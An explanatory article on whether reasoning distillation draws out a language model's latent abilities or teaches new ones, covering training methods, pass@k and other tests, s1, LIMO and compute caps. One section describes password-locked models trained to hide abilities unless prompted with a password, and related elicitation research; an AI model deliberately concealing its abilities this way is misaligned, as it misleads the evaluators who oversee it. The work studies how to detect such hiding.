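# Reasoning distillation: drawing out a base model's latent ability or teaching it new skill

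## What is reasoning distillation, and what is the dispute about?

Reasoning distillation uses a stronger language model (the teacher) to make another model (the student) better at problems that take many steps, such as competition mathematics. In the most common form, the teacher writes out solutions, including its checks and false starts, and the student learns to reproduce them one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. The method is effective and inexpensive, but researchers disagree about whether it works by bringing out an ability the student already had from its earlier training or by teaching it a new one.

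### From base model to reasoning model

Training starts with pretraining, in which developers run a very large amount of text through the model and adjust its parameters, the numbers that determine its output, so that it predicts each next token better. Marjanović, Patel and colleagues report in *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) that DeepSeek-V3, which the Chinese company DeepSeek later turned into a reasoning model called R1, was pretrained on 14.8 trillion tokens. Pretraining produces a base model, which continues whatever text it is given. Given an exam question, it may produce an answer, but it may just as well produce another question, because exam papers in the training text list one question after another.

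Post-training is all the training a model gets after pretraining. Much of it is fine-tuning, which means further training on a smaller set of chosen examples. Fine-tuning on requests paired with good replies produces an instruction-tuned model, which answers a question instead of continuing the text. A reasoning model has had a different kind of post-training, after which it writes out its reasoning at length before answering.

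One base model can have several such descendants. *Olmo 3* (2025) documents a family of models whose developers released the training data and intermediate versions along with the finished models. *Represented but misread* (2026), a comparison of models before and after post-training, lists three lines that start from the same 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 base: "Think" for explicit reasoning, "Instruct" for conversation, and "RL-Zero", which skips fine-tuning and goes straight to reinforcement learning. The student in a distillation experiment can be a base model or an instruction-tuned one, and the choice matters because some of an instruction-tuned model's abilities come from earlier post-training.

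The usual description of these stages already leans towards one side of the dispute. *On-Policy Distillation*, a guide from the American AI company Thinking Machines, describes pretraining as teaching general capacities, including broad reasoning, while post-training "elicits targeted behavior", including working through maths problems. That may be right, but it is a hypothesis about post-training rather than part of its definition.

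### What a reasoning trace looks like

A reasoning trace is a written step-by-step solution, including checks and false starts, that serves as a training example. Marjanović and colleagues print one that R1 wrote for a school maths problem, which asks how many bolts of fibre a robe takes in total if it needs 2 bolts of blue and half that much white.

A pupil would write 2 + 1 = 3, but R1's trace runs to several paragraphs. It restates the problem, calculates that half of 2 is 1, and adds the two numbers to get 3. It then repeats the sum as a check, beginning "Wait, let me make sure I'm not making a mistake here". Next it raises the possibility that "half that much" might refer to something other than the blue fibre, and rejects this after returning to the wording. It also rejects another reading, half of the total, on grammatical grounds. The trace then gives 3 as the final answer, and a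 numbered solution for the reader follows.

Nearly all of this is unnecessary for such an easy sum. On harder problems, the same habits can help a model recover from a bad start, but they can also do harm. R1 was asked how many ways eight people can sit around a table if three of them want to sit together. It reached the correct answer, 720, on its first pass, then went through at least twenty more cycles, some of which gave 240 or 480. A trace therefore contains both the mathematics and a way of working (when to check, when to try another route), and much of the dispute is about which of these the student gets from it.

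### Three kinds of post-training

Trace distillation is supervised fine-tuning of a student on traces that a teacher wrote. What goes in is a set of questions, each with a trace and a final answer. Developers usually throw out the bad ones: *HEAL* (2026), a proposal for improving the method, starts from the standard recipe of sampling solutions from the teacher and keeping those that pass a quality check. Training then minimises the next-token loss

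$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

averaged over the whole set. Here $x$ is the question and $y_1, \dots, y_T$ are the tokens of the teacher's solution. The term $p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$ is the probability that the student, with parameters $\theta$, gives to the teacher's next token after reading the question and the solution so far. Suppose the trace has "Wait" at some point. If the student gave that token a probability of 50%, it adds about 0.7 to the loss; if the student gave it 1%, it adds about 4.6. The training thus pushes hardest where the teacher did something the student would not have done. The loss is the same as in pretraining, and only the text is different.

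The trained student writes its own traces on new questions. Thinking Machines fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter base model from Alibaba's Qwen family on traces for 400,000 prompts. The student then scored 60% on AIME24, the 30 problems of the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination. Traces can be hard to obtain, however. In *Lecture 7* of his course on post-training, Lambert notes that companies with closed models stopped returning traces to users, so distillation shifted towards teachers whose parameters anyone can download.

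A known weakness of trace distillation is that the student trains only on the teacher's text. Once the student makes a mistake, it has to continue from text that no teacher would have written, and the traces don't show it how. Song and Zheng (2026), in *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models*, connect this to an older result about learning from demonstrations. A learner with a small error rate on the expert's states can, in the worst case, accumulate error that grows with the square of the number of steps. This is a practical concern because a trace may run to thousands of tokens.

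Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR, does without the teacher. What goes in is a set of problems whose answers a program can check. The model writes its own attempts, the program marks them, and training raises the probability of the attempts that earned a reward. DeepSeek-AI (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, describes the best-known case, a model called R1-Zero. The company took the DeepSeek-V3 base model and gave it no traces to imitate. For each question the model wrote 16 attempts, and each attempt earned a reward for a correct final answer and another for keeping to the required layout. The training algorithm then compared each attempt with the rest of its group:

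$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_{16})}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_{16})}$$

where $r_i$ is the reward of attempt $i$ and $A_i$ decides how far its tokens become more or less likely. Leave the layout reward aside and suppose that 4 of the 16 attempts are right, each worth 1. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so a right attempt gets about +1.7 and a wrong one about −0.6. Every token in an attempt shares the same verdict, including the good steps of a solution that went wrong at the end.

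Over the whole run, R1-Zero's average chance of solving an AIME24 problem in a single attempt rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its solutions grew longer, and at one point the word "wait" suddenly became much more frequent in them. But Kim, Shrestha and colleagues point out in *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation* (2025) that a question has no influence on the update if all the attempts at it fail. RLVR is relevant to the dispute about distillation because it trains a model on its own attempts, without outside solutions, and so gives some idea of how far the model can get on its own. The two methods can also be combined, as when DeepSeek used R1, which had itself gone through reinforcement learning, as the teacher for a set of smaller models.

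On-policy distillation takes something from each. The student writes the solution, as in RLVR, and a teacher scores each token of it. In the version that Thinking Machines used, the score of a token is

$$\log p_{\text{teacher}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) - \log p_{\text{student}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

so a token that the teacher finds likelier than the student does gets a positive score and becomes more probable. If the student gave a token 50% and the teacher would have given it 1%, the score is about −3.9. Averaged over the student's own writing, and with the sign reversed, these scores make up a quantity called the reverse Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the student behaves exactly like the teacher.

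Thinking Machines compares the three methods to ways of learning chess. RLVR is like playing without a coach and learning only who won, trace distillation is like watching a grandmaster play from positions a novice will rarely reach, and on-policy distillation is like having each of your own moves graded. In one of the company's examples, the student treated a question about ice cubes in a frying pan as pure arithmetic and overlooked that ice melts. The teacher gave the heaviest penalties to the tokens that began the misleading lines of thought. It did not penalize the wrong final answer, because that answer followed from the preceding tokens.

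About 150 steps of on-policy distillation raised the AIME24 score of the student that had reached 60% to 70%. But Song and Zheng note that when the teacher scores only the tokens the student picked, training gives little direct boost to an alternative to which the student assigns almost no probability. The teacher and student also usually have to split text into the same tokens, which partly explains Lambert's observation that the method does well within one developer's family of models.

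### The two positions

On the elicitation view, the traces show a model how to use what it already knows. Pretraining text is full of textbooks, worked exams and forum answers, so a base model may know the theorems and techniques but fail to use them because it answers too soon or never rechecks a step. *LIMO* (2025), one of the two studies that made very small sets of traces famous, sets two conditions: the prerequisite knowledge must be latent in the model's parameters, and the examples must demonstrate systematic, extended problem-solving. R1-Zero lends this view some support, since it began to check and rethink its work with no traces to copy. So does a finding by Ding and Zhang, cited by Tang and Yang in *On-Policy Distillation Teaches New Skills but Not New Knowledge* (2026), that only suppressing the student's own low-probability tokens, without a teacher, can match the reasoning gains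 of on-policy distillation.

On the transfer view, the traces add something the model lacked. A stronger teacher may use a lemma the student never met, or combine familiar steps in a way the student never does. Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, point out that the fine-tuning loss doesn't restrict where the target text comes from. If the source is rich enough, the student can learn by imitation to do things it would not have done by itself. A controlled experiment by Tang and Yang, using artificial facts, seems to support this view. Their students had memorised the facts and could use them in a chain, but almost never when a problem branched. After on-policy distillation from a teacher that could handle branches, they solved most branching problems, including some with a shape that neither they nor the teacher had seen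 in training.

Each position is probably true of some abilities. Kim and colleagues distinguish the reasoning patterns in a teacher's responses from the domain knowledge in them, and a student may already have one but lack the other. For example, it may be able to check its work but do so too rarely, and not know a particular theorem at all. In Tang and Yang's experiment, the students picked up the skill of handling branches but mostly did not pick up new facts. Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, goes further and argues that whether distillation draws out ability or teaches it always depends on the state of the base model on the task at hand. The hard case for Qu's scheme is a model that can carry out every step of a solution but almost never puts the steps together. If training teaches it to do so, the two sides can still disagree about whether the model gained a new ability, because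 it could already do each step but rarely produced the whole solution.

Li and Liu define elicitation as making behaviour that was already within the model's practical reach more reliable, and creation as extending that reach. They argue that fine-tuning and reinforcement learning can each do either. Both elicitation and creation can raise a model's score, so researchers have turned to other tests, such as counting the problems a model solves when it is allowed many attempts at each.

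### Why the answer matters to a compute cap

A compute cap is a legal limit on the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) a developer may use to train a model. Such a cap mainly limits pretraining, because distillation takes little compute. Thinking Machines estimates that its round of trace distillation on 400,000 prompts took roughly 1.2 × 10²¹ FLOP, including the compute the teacher used to write the traces. Pretraining DeepSeek-V3 took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, based on the usual estimate of six operations per active parameter per token, with 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion tokens. That is more than two thousand times as much, though the ratio is only a rough guide because the models differ in size. If traces can give a small model abilities that it didn't gain in pretraining, a developer could stay under the cap and make up much of the difference in ability by distilling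 from a stronger teacher. If traces only bring out abilities the model already gained in pretraining, a cap on pretraining also limits what distillation can achieve.

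## How can one tell a latent ability from a new one?

An ability is latent if a model has it but does not normally show it. This is hard to check because failing a problem doesn't reveal whether the model lacks the skill or just doesn't use it. Researchers have tested for latent ability by letting the model try many times, measuring how little training brings the ability out, calculating the probability the base model assigns to the trained model's solutions, or looking at what happens inside the model. These tests can give different results for the same model, and some of the disagreement about distillation comes from people relying on different tests.

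### Letting the model try many times

The usual score for a reasoning model is pass@1, the average chance that a single attempt is correct. A low pass@1 doesn't show that a problem is beyond the model, which may solve it one time in twenty. Researchers therefore also report pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in $k$ attempts. If the chance of solving problem $i$ in one attempt is $p_i$, the chance of failing $k$ independent attempts in a row is $(1-p_i)^k$. Over $N$ problems, the expected score is

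$$\text{pass@}k = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[1-(1-p_i)^k\right]$$

A model that solves a problem 5% of the time has a 96% chance of solving it at least once in 64 attempts. A model's coverage is the set of problems it solves at least once in a large, stated number of attempts. One test for new ability is to compare coverage before and after training. If training raises pass@1, the success rate on a single attempt, without adding problems to the coverage, the test counts the gain as latent ability. Problems added to the coverage are a sign of new ability.

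The two scores can move in opposite directions, as Kim and colleagues show with an example of three problems. One model solves two of them 90% of the time and the third 0.3% of the time. A second model solves each of the three half the time. The first model has the higher pass@1, at 60% against 50%. With 256 attempts, the second model is practically certain to solve all three problems. The first is practically certain to solve two but has only a 54% chance on the third, so its pass@256 is about 85% against 100%. Training that turned the second model into the first would look like progress on an ordinary single-attempt test, even though the third problem had become much harder to solve.

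*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) made pass@k central to the dispute. It reports that base models overtake their RLVR-trained versions when $k$ is large, but that a distilled model stays ahead of its base.

The test needs a cutoff, because with unlimited attempts every ability would count as latent. Ordinary sampling gives every token a probability above zero, so every possible text has some chance of appearing, including a correct solution to any problem. Yue and colleagues point out that even choosing tokens at random would eventually produce a correct solution if $k$ were astronomically large. Kim and colleagues therefore treat a problem as within a model's reach only if $p$ is above a small threshold, typically between 0.001 and 0.01.

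Checking whether $p$ is above the threshold takes many attempts, and even 256 failures in a row leave some doubt. The largest $p$ compatible with them at 95% confidence solves $(1-p)^{256} = 0.05$, which gives about 0.012. A model with zero correct answers therefore probably succeeds less than about once in 80 attempts, but it may still succeed sometimes. The lopsided model's chance of 0.003 on the third problem is within the usual range of thresholds, and all 256 attempts would fail in 46% of runs, so two teams could run the same test on this model and disagree about its coverage.

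A fixed cutoff is also harder to meet on long problems. If a model gets each step right half the time, it will solve a ten-step problem about once in a thousand attempts and a twenty-step problem about once in a million. If training raised its reliability to 95% per step, it would solve the twenty-step problem more than a third of the time. A sampling test would count this as a new ability, although the model could already do every step. This is the hard case for Qu's scheme, and the pass@k result depends on the cutoff chosen.

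Lucky guesses have the opposite effect, making a model look more capable than it is. The answers to AIME24 problems are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a model guessing at random would have a 23% chance of getting a problem right at least once in 256 attempts, and a 64% chance in 1,024. Yue and colleagues checked for lucky guesses by reading solutions to problems that models rarely got right. On GSM8K, a set of school word problems, the base model solved 25 problems at least once but less than 5% of the time, and for 24 of them at least one attempt contained sound reasoning. The same was true of five out of six such problems on AIME24, leaving aside one unclear case. These results suggest that guessing doesn't explain most of the rare successes, though the AIME24 sample is tiny. Guessing is less of a concern with programming problems, because a program that passes a full set of tests is very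 unlikely to be a guess.

Coverage also depends on how one runs the model. Yue and colleagues gave the base models no worked examples in the prompt, to keep the comparison with the trained models fair, and found that the base models often produced badly formatted or nonsensical text. A better prompt might have raised $p$ on many problems. Their sampling settings also dropped the least likely tokens at each step, which makes some solutions impossible to sample. A claim about coverage therefore applies to a model with a particular prompt, sampling method and value of $k$.

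### How few examples does it take?

If a model already has an ability, a little training should be enough to bring it out. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, tested this on models whose abilities they had deliberately hidden. A password-locked model performs well when the prompt contains a password and imitates a much weaker model when it doesn't. For example, they trained a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model to imitate a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model's poor answers to programming problems unless the prompt contained the password. They then fine-tuned the locked model on good answers, without the password, and measured how much of the hidden performance came back.

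On tasks with long answers, training on a single good example often restored most of the locked model's hidden ability. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many academic subjects, restoring it took a few hundred examples, perhaps because a one-letter answer contains much less information than a full worked one. Training on examples from one area of mathematics also restored ability in the others. When the examples came from a weaker model, Llama 7B, the locked model often remained well below its hidden level of performance, however many examples it trained on.

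Reinforcement learning often recovered the ability too, but only if the locked model was good enough to begin with. A model that imitated Pythia, which is very bad at competition mathematics, rarely produced a correct solution that training could reward, so it recovered less of its ability. A model that had learned to produce random tokens when the password was absent didn't recover, although it still had the ability. If RLVR fails to bring out an ability, that is therefore only weak evidence that the model lacks it.

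Greenblatt and colleagues show that a few examples can be enough to unlock a latent ability. But a simple new skill may also take only a few examples, so needing few doesn't prove that an ability was latent. Natural cases may also differ from password-locked ones. The researchers had usually trained the model to do well at the task before locking it, so the ability may have been unusually easy to recover, and the lock may be no more than a simple rule about the password. In a toy experiment, small models that had the lock from the start of training needed two to four times as many examples to unlock as models that were locked afterwards, though this was still not many.

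"Only a thousand examples" can also describe very different amounts of training, depending on how long the examples are. A thousand multiple-choice answers come to a thousand letters, but a thousand reasoning traces may come to several million tokens.

### Counting trained parameters

Another measure of how much training an ability needs is the number of parameters that have to change. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* (2025) reports experiments that trained a small, random selection of a model's parameters and froze the rest. Training as few as 10 to 100 parameters could close up to half of the performance gap between the pretrained model and a fully fine-tuned one. Closing 95% of the gap took thousands to tens of thousands, still a tiny fraction of a model with billions.

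In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) trained even fewer parameters, using Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an instruction-tuned model with 7.6 billion parameters. They left the original weights alone and added a correction to them. They fixed the possible directions of the correction in advance, so training only had to choose 13 numbers that set how far to move along each. Reinforcement learning on GSM8K then raised the model's score from 76% to 91%. The 13 numbers take up 26 bytes, about as much as a short phrase. It is hard to see how 26 bytes could contain a method for solving word problems, which suggests that training drew out an ability the model already had.

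But the number of parameters needed depends heavily on the training method. When Morris and colleagues fine-tuned the same 13 parameters on worked solutions, the score reached only 83%. With 120 parameters, fine-tuning gave 84% and reinforcement learning 95%. They estimate that fine-tuning needs updates 100 to 1,000 times larger to match reinforcement learning. They argue that fine-tuning makes the model reproduce every token of a solution, including wording that has nothing to do with the answer, while a right-or-wrong reward conveys at most one bit per attempt, all of it about the answer. If they are right, trace distillation may need many parameters even when the ability was latent, because the student is also storing the teacher's way of writing.

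There are two reasons to be cautious about the number 13. First, the paper's comparison across several tests lists the same model at 88% on GSM8K before this training, a figure from earlier work, so part of the 15-point gain may come from the prompt or the answer format. Second, a small update can take a lot of computation to find. The model wrote about 90,000 solutions during training, making four attempts at each of 7,500 problems and repeating this three times. Training 13 parameters on harder problems gave about two thirds of the gain from training all 7.6 billion, averaged over six mathematics tests.

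### Counting bits

It is hard to compare a number of examples with a number of parameters, or either of them with a good prompt, which changes no parameters at all. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, put all three on one scale. The hypothesis in the title is close to the elicitation view: models learn nearly all their knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and later training merely brings them to the surface. To make this measurable, they define the complexity of a task, for a given model, as the length of the shortest program that reaches a given score with the model's help:

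$$C(T_\delta \mid \theta) = \min_P \{\text{len}(P) : \text{score}_T(P_\theta) \ge \delta\}$$

Here $T$ is the task, $\delta$ the target score, $\theta$ the model's weights and $P_\theta$ a program $P$ that can use those weights. The program may contain training examples, a small set of extra parameters or a prompt, all of which add to its length. Nobody can compute the true minimum length, so the researchers built programs of all three kinds and took the shortest as an upper limit. Even if that program is long, a shorter one may exist.

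Vergara-Browne and colleagues found that a program of 151 kilobytes was enough for strong performance on some of the tasks they tried. When they compared the same models at different stages of training, strong performance first became possible after pretraining, but getting the most out of the pretrained model typically took programs of megabytes to gigabytes. Post-training reduced the required length by several orders of magnitude. The weights of a 7-billion-parameter model take up about 14 gigabytes at the usual precision, so a program of a gigabyte or more is a substantial addition, and "latent" seems a generous word for an ability that requires one. They found no principled cutoff, and reported the whole trade-off between program length and score.

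Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, instead measure how much a model learns from its training data that also helps it on new data. They explain the measure with two people, Alice and Bob, who have identical copies of a model and have agreed on how to train it. Both have the training questions, but only Alice has the answers. She sends them to Bob one at a time, using a code based on the model's current predictions. An answer to which the model assigns probability $p$ takes $-\log_2 p$ bits to send, so an answer with probability 1/2 takes one bit and an answer with probability 1/16 takes four. After each answer, they both train their copies on it, and as the model improves, later answers take fewer bits.

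The excess description length, or EDL, is the total number of bits Alice sends, minus what it would cost to send the same number of new answers with the finished model:

$$\text{EDL} = (c_1 + c_2 + \dots + c_n) - n\,c_{\text{final}}$$

Here $n$ is the number of answers, $c_i$ is the model's loss on answer $i$ just before it trains on that answer, and $c_{\text{final}}$ is the finished model's average loss on new answers.

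In an invented case with five examples, each answer takes 4 bits to encode before training and 1 bit after it. If the model learns the task from the first example, the five answers might take 4, 1, 1, 1 and 1 bits, or 8 in total. Subtracting the 5 bits that the trained model would need leaves an EDL of 3 bits. If the model learns slowly, the answers might take 4, 4, 3.5, 3 and 2.5 bits, which leaves an EDL of 12. The scores before and after training are the same in both cases, but the slow learner had to take in four times as much information.

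Donoway and colleagues expect a latent ability to behave like the quick case, because the model only has to find out which of its abilities to use. Asked "What is 2 + 2?", a model might reply "4", "A simple addition problem" or "2 × 2", and one example may be enough to show which kind of answer is wanted. When a new skill has many parts, the model can't do well on new questions until it has met most of them. As the dataset grows, EDL per example therefore falls from the start for elicitation, while for teaching it may rise first and fall only once most of the parts are familiar.

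*Bits That Count* (2026) tests this across several model families and on tasks from arithmetic to multi-step reasoning, and finds that elicitation takes orders of magnitude less information than teaching to reach similar performance. Perhaps the best evidence comes from an intervention in which Donoway and colleagues first taught a model a relevant skill, such as multiplication. A task that had shown the teaching pattern then showed the elicitation pattern, and the information it needed fell by a factor of roughly 10 to 100. The researchers knew the ability was present because they had just taught it, much as Greenblatt and colleagues knew which ability the password unlocked.

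EDL depends on the training recipe. If the learning rate is too low, the answers take many bits to encode for longer, which can make elicitation look like teaching. A rule that applies to few problems adds little to the total, so EDL could barely change when a student learns a theorem that is new to it but rarely useful. Learning the answer format distorts the early part of the curve, so Donoway and colleagues recommend scoring only the tokens of the answer itself. That is awkward for reasoning traces, where the final answer may be a single number and the disputed ability is in the thousands of tokens before it. The framework covers only supervised fine-tuning, so it can't yet compare distillation with RLVR.

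### How probable does the base model find the solutions?

One can also take a solution that the trained model wrote and ask how likely the base model would have been to write it. The usual measure, which Yue and colleagues use, is perplexity. If $\mathcal{L}$ is the base model's next-token loss, added up over a solution of $T$ tokens, then

$$\text{perplexity} = e^{\mathcal{L}/T}$$

A model that gave each token in a solution a probability of 50% would have a perplexity of 2, and the lowest possible value is 1. Low perplexity under the base model suggests that the solution is the kind of text the base model would write without distillation, which is evidence of elicitation.

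Yue and colleagues picked two AIME24 problems at random and collected 16 solutions to each from a base model and 16 from its RLVR-trained version. The base model assigned the trained model's solutions about the same probability as its own more typical ones. Yue and colleagues conclude that the base model could already produce the trained model's reasoning. Two problems are weak evidence for this, and the measure also has a more general limitation.

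Perplexity is averaged over all the tokens in a solution, so it can be low even when the solution depends on a step that the base model would almost never take. Suppose a solution has 1,000 tokens and the base model gives the token that introduces the key idea a probability of 1 in 10,000. That token raises the perplexity by less than 1%. Conversely, a teacher's unfamiliar style may raise the perplexity of a solution whose mathematics the student knows well.

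### What does each test count as elicitation?

Researchers can look for signs of a latent ability in a model's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text. They can also add a fixed vector to the activations, which is called steering, to see whether the ability appears. But steering can miss an ability the model has. In *The Elicitation Game* (Hofstätter, Van Der Weij and colleagues, 2025), it failed to bring out some deliberately hidden abilities that fine-tuning could recover.

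Sampling and perplexity tests can give opposite results. The model that gets each of twenty steps right half the time would need about a million attempts to solve the problem, so a sampling test with any practical $k$ would classify later success as a new ability. But if each step depends on one token in a 1,000-token solution, and the model gives each of the other 980 tokens a probability near 1, its perplexity on the correct solution is about 1.01, and by that measure it already had the ability.

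| Test | Counts as elicitation if | Main way it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling | the base model already solves the problem at least once in $k$ attempts | the result depends on $k$, and lucky guesses count as solutions |
| Examples | a few good examples are enough | a simple new skill may also need only a few |
| Trained parameters | changing a tiny share of them closes most of the gap | the number depends on the training method |
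| Program length | a short program reaches the target score | there is no agreed limit for "short" |
| Excess description length | the total is small and the amount per example falls from the start | the training recipe and answer format affect it |
| Likelihood | the base model has low perplexity on the trained model's solutions | the average can hide one decisive, unlikely step |
| Internal evidence | the base model's activations already show the ability, or steering brings it out | a failed search doesn't show that the ability is missing |

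## What did s1 and LIMO show with about a thousand traces?

Two studies from early 2025, s1 and LIMO, popularized the claim that reasoning distillation mainly draws out latent ability. Each fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter model on about a thousand reasoning traces and raised its AIME24 score by more than 20 percentage points. Both concluded that the model must already have had the ability, since a thousand examples seemed far too few to teach competition mathematics. Other researchers have since obtained similar gains. But these results support the conclusion less directly than they may seem to, partly because the number of examples doesn't reflect much of what went into choosing and writing them.

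### Training s1

*s1* (Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues, 2025) began with 59,029 questions from 16 sources. Just over half were maths problems from websites, and the rest ranged from science olympiads and law-school admission tests to crosswords. The team added 182 questions from Stanford's PhD qualifying exams in probability and 23 brain-teasers of the kind trading firms use in job interviews. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking wrote a reasoning trace and an answer for each question.

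The team then filtered this collection in stages. Removing failed requests and badly formatted questions left 51,581. Two Qwen models, including the one the team planned to train, then attempted each question, and the team dropped every question that either model got right, leaving 24,496. For the final thousand, the team took 384 questions from sources it considered especially good, then filled the remaining places by repeatedly picking a subject at random and drawing a question from it, favouring questions with long traces. The resulting dataset, s1K, covers about 50 subjects and contains 4.7 million tokens.

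A grading model judged only 53.6% of the traces in s1K correct. Muennighoff and colleagues kept the rest because they wanted the traces to capture the reasoning process, and the results suggest that the student learned something other than correct answers.

The student was Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an instruction-tuned model. Training it for five passes through s1K took 26 minutes on 16 Nvidia H100 chips and used roughly 4.5 × 10¹⁸ FLOP by the usual estimate. Its AIME24 score rose from 26.7% to 50.0%, compared with 60.0% for the teacher, Gemini. Its score also rose from 84.0% to 92.6% on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems of mixed difficulty, and from 49.0% to 56.6% on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 PhD-level science questions.

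Muennighoff and colleagues hypothesize that pretraining on trillions of tokens had already exposed the model to large amounts of reasoning, and that fine-tuning "just activates it". The closest they come to testing this is comparing the trained student with the untrained model when the latter makes 64 attempts at each problem and submits its most common answer. The untrained model still scored lower. But voting only helps when the right answer is also the most frequent one, so the result is weak evidence about whether the untrained model could sometimes reach the right answer.

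### Budget forcing

The s1 team raised the AIME24 score further, to 56.7%, with a technique called budget forcing, which controls how long a model reasons before it answers. A reasoning model normally produces a special marker when it finishes reasoning. To shorten the reasoning, the software inserts this marker early, which makes the model give its best answer so far. To lengthen it, the software blocks the marker and adds "Wait", and the model continues reasoning. In one example, the model had counted two r's in "raspberry" and was about to answer. After the software added "Wait", the model reread the question, counted again and found three.

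The gain on AIME24 was two problems out of 30 and required adding "Wait" four times, which gave a slightly lower MATH500 score than adding it twice. By six additions, the AIME24 score had levelled off, and blocking the marker too often can send the model into repetitive loops. The choice of word may matter less than the example suggests. With two insertions, "Wait" scored 53.3%, one problem more than "Hmm" and "Alternatively", which both scored 50.0%.

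Budget forcing changes none of the model's parameters, so any improvement it brings is elicitation. But it elicits an ability from a student already trained on the traces, so we can't tell from the improvement whether the student had that ability before training.

### Did it matter which thousand?

Muennighoff and colleagues also trained the same starting model on other selections from their collection. In this comparison, s1K gave 50.0% on AIME24, while a thousand traces picked at random gave 36.7%. A thousand spread evenly over subjects, regardless of difficulty, gave 26.7%, the same as the model's score before this training. The thousand longest traces also did worse than s1K, although the 95% confidence interval for the difference on AIME24 just reached zero. Training on all 59,000 traces gave 53.3% but took 394 chip-hours, compared with 7 for s1K.

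The experiment doesn't establish whether the other 58,000 traces added anything, because the confidence interval for the difference between the full set and s1K ran from −13 to +20 points. It might have missed an advantage for the full set as large as s1K's advantage over the random selection.

The poor result from the evenly spread traces is some evidence against the elicitation view. If the model only needed a cue to start reasoning at length, almost any thousand traces should have provided one, since Greenblatt and colleagues could often unlock a hidden ability with a single example. A possible reply is that easy questions tend to produce short traces, which poorly demonstrate how to work through a hard problem. The MATH500 scores fit this fairly well, since every selection reached at least 90% on that easier test.

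The endings of the traces also mattered. Another s1 experiment limited training examples to 4,096 tokens, which cut off 74% of them. The resulting student generated about 20,700 tokens of reasoning per AIME24 problem and scored 30.0%, while a student trained on complete traces generated about 7,000 tokens and scored 50.0%. The first student's training data contained plenty of long reasoning but few traces that reached a conclusion and gave an answer.

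Changing the teacher had a large effect. A week after releasing s1, the team replaced Gemini's traces with DeepSeek R1's for the same thousand questions and trained a new student, s1.1, from the same starting model. Without budget forcing, the score rose from 50.0% to 56.7% on AIME24 and from 26.7% to 50.0% on AIME25, the 2025 edition of the exam. Adding "Wait" once or twice no longer improved either score. R1's traces may simply be better demonstrations of skills the student already had, but a stronger teacher may also have taught it new ones, and this comparison can't separate the two explanations.

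### The LIMO hypothesis

*LIMO* makes the elicitation claim more explicit. It hypothesizes that when pretraining has given a model comprehensive knowledge of a subject, a small number of carefully designed demonstrations is enough to produce sophisticated reasoning about that subject. Under this hypothesis, the number needed depends on the model's knowledge and the quality of the examples, not on the complexity of the task.

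The first version of the paper reported that 817 problems with traces raised Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, the same starting model as in s1, from 16.5% to 57.1% on AIME24. A later revision uses a new selection of 800 problems and reports 63.3%. The public repository for *LIMO* now lists the 817-problem dataset as a legacy version. The main figures changed as follows:

| | First version | Revised version |
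|---|---|---|
| Problems in the training set | 817 | 800 |
| AIME24 after training | 57.1% | 63.3% |
| AIME24 for the older Qwen1.5 model, same traces | 10.0% | 9.2% |
| Average gain over a model trained on NuminaMath | 40.5 points | 45.8 points |
| Average gain over its own starting model | 22.9 points | 28.2 points |

In the revised version, the researchers started with tens of millions of problems and discarded those that a 7-billion-parameter maths model could solve within four attempts. A much stronger model then attempted each remaining problem 32 times, and the researchers kept only the 2,125 that it solved between one and three times. DeepSeek had made this stronger model through distillation, by fine-tuning a 32-billion-parameter Qwen base model on 800,000 traces.

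Three reasoning models, including R1, generated candidate solutions. *LIMO* scored these solutions with a formula based only on their wording. Length counted for 30% of the score, words such as "check" and "verify" for 20%, tentative words such as "perhaps" for 25%, and connecting words such as "therefore" for 25%. The 800 problems with the highest-scoring solutions became the training set.

To test whether this kind of quality matters, LIMO took 500 problems with several correct solutions each, sorted the solutions into five levels by score, and trained a separate model on each level. Models trained on higher levels did better on AIME24 and MATH500. All the solutions were correct, so correctness can't explain the difference. But the formula rewards length, so the higher-scoring solutions were probably longer, and the experiment doesn't show whether the student benefited from the checking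 and hedging or just from the extra text.

A similar experiment varied the difficulty of the problems by training separate models on 500 easy problems, 500 harder ones and 500 from past AIME exams, all with solutions by R1. The choice of problems alone made a difference of 16 points on AIME24, where the AIME-trained model scored 51.5%. That model had an advantage on AIME24 because it had practised on the same kind of problem, but it also scored 91.2% on MATH500 without training on any problems from that source.

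### Do the LIMO experiments support the hypothesis?

LIMO's most important experiment for the dispute trained two models of the same size and architecture on the same traces. One was Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, and the other was the older Qwen1.5-32B-Chat, whose pretraining data was weaker in mathematics and code. In the first version of the paper, the newer model scored 57.1% on AIME24 and the older one 10.0%. The gap is wider in the revision. If the traces had supplied the ability, one might expect the older model to have gained much more from them.

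This is good evidence that the traces are not enough by themselves, but weaker evidence that the newer model already had the ability. A pupil who knows algebra will learn more from a calculus course than one who doesn't, even if neither knew any calculus beforehand. Similarly, the older model may have lacked the background to learn from the traces, and the newer one may still have learned something new from them. The two models also had different post-training, so pretraining may not explain the whole gap.

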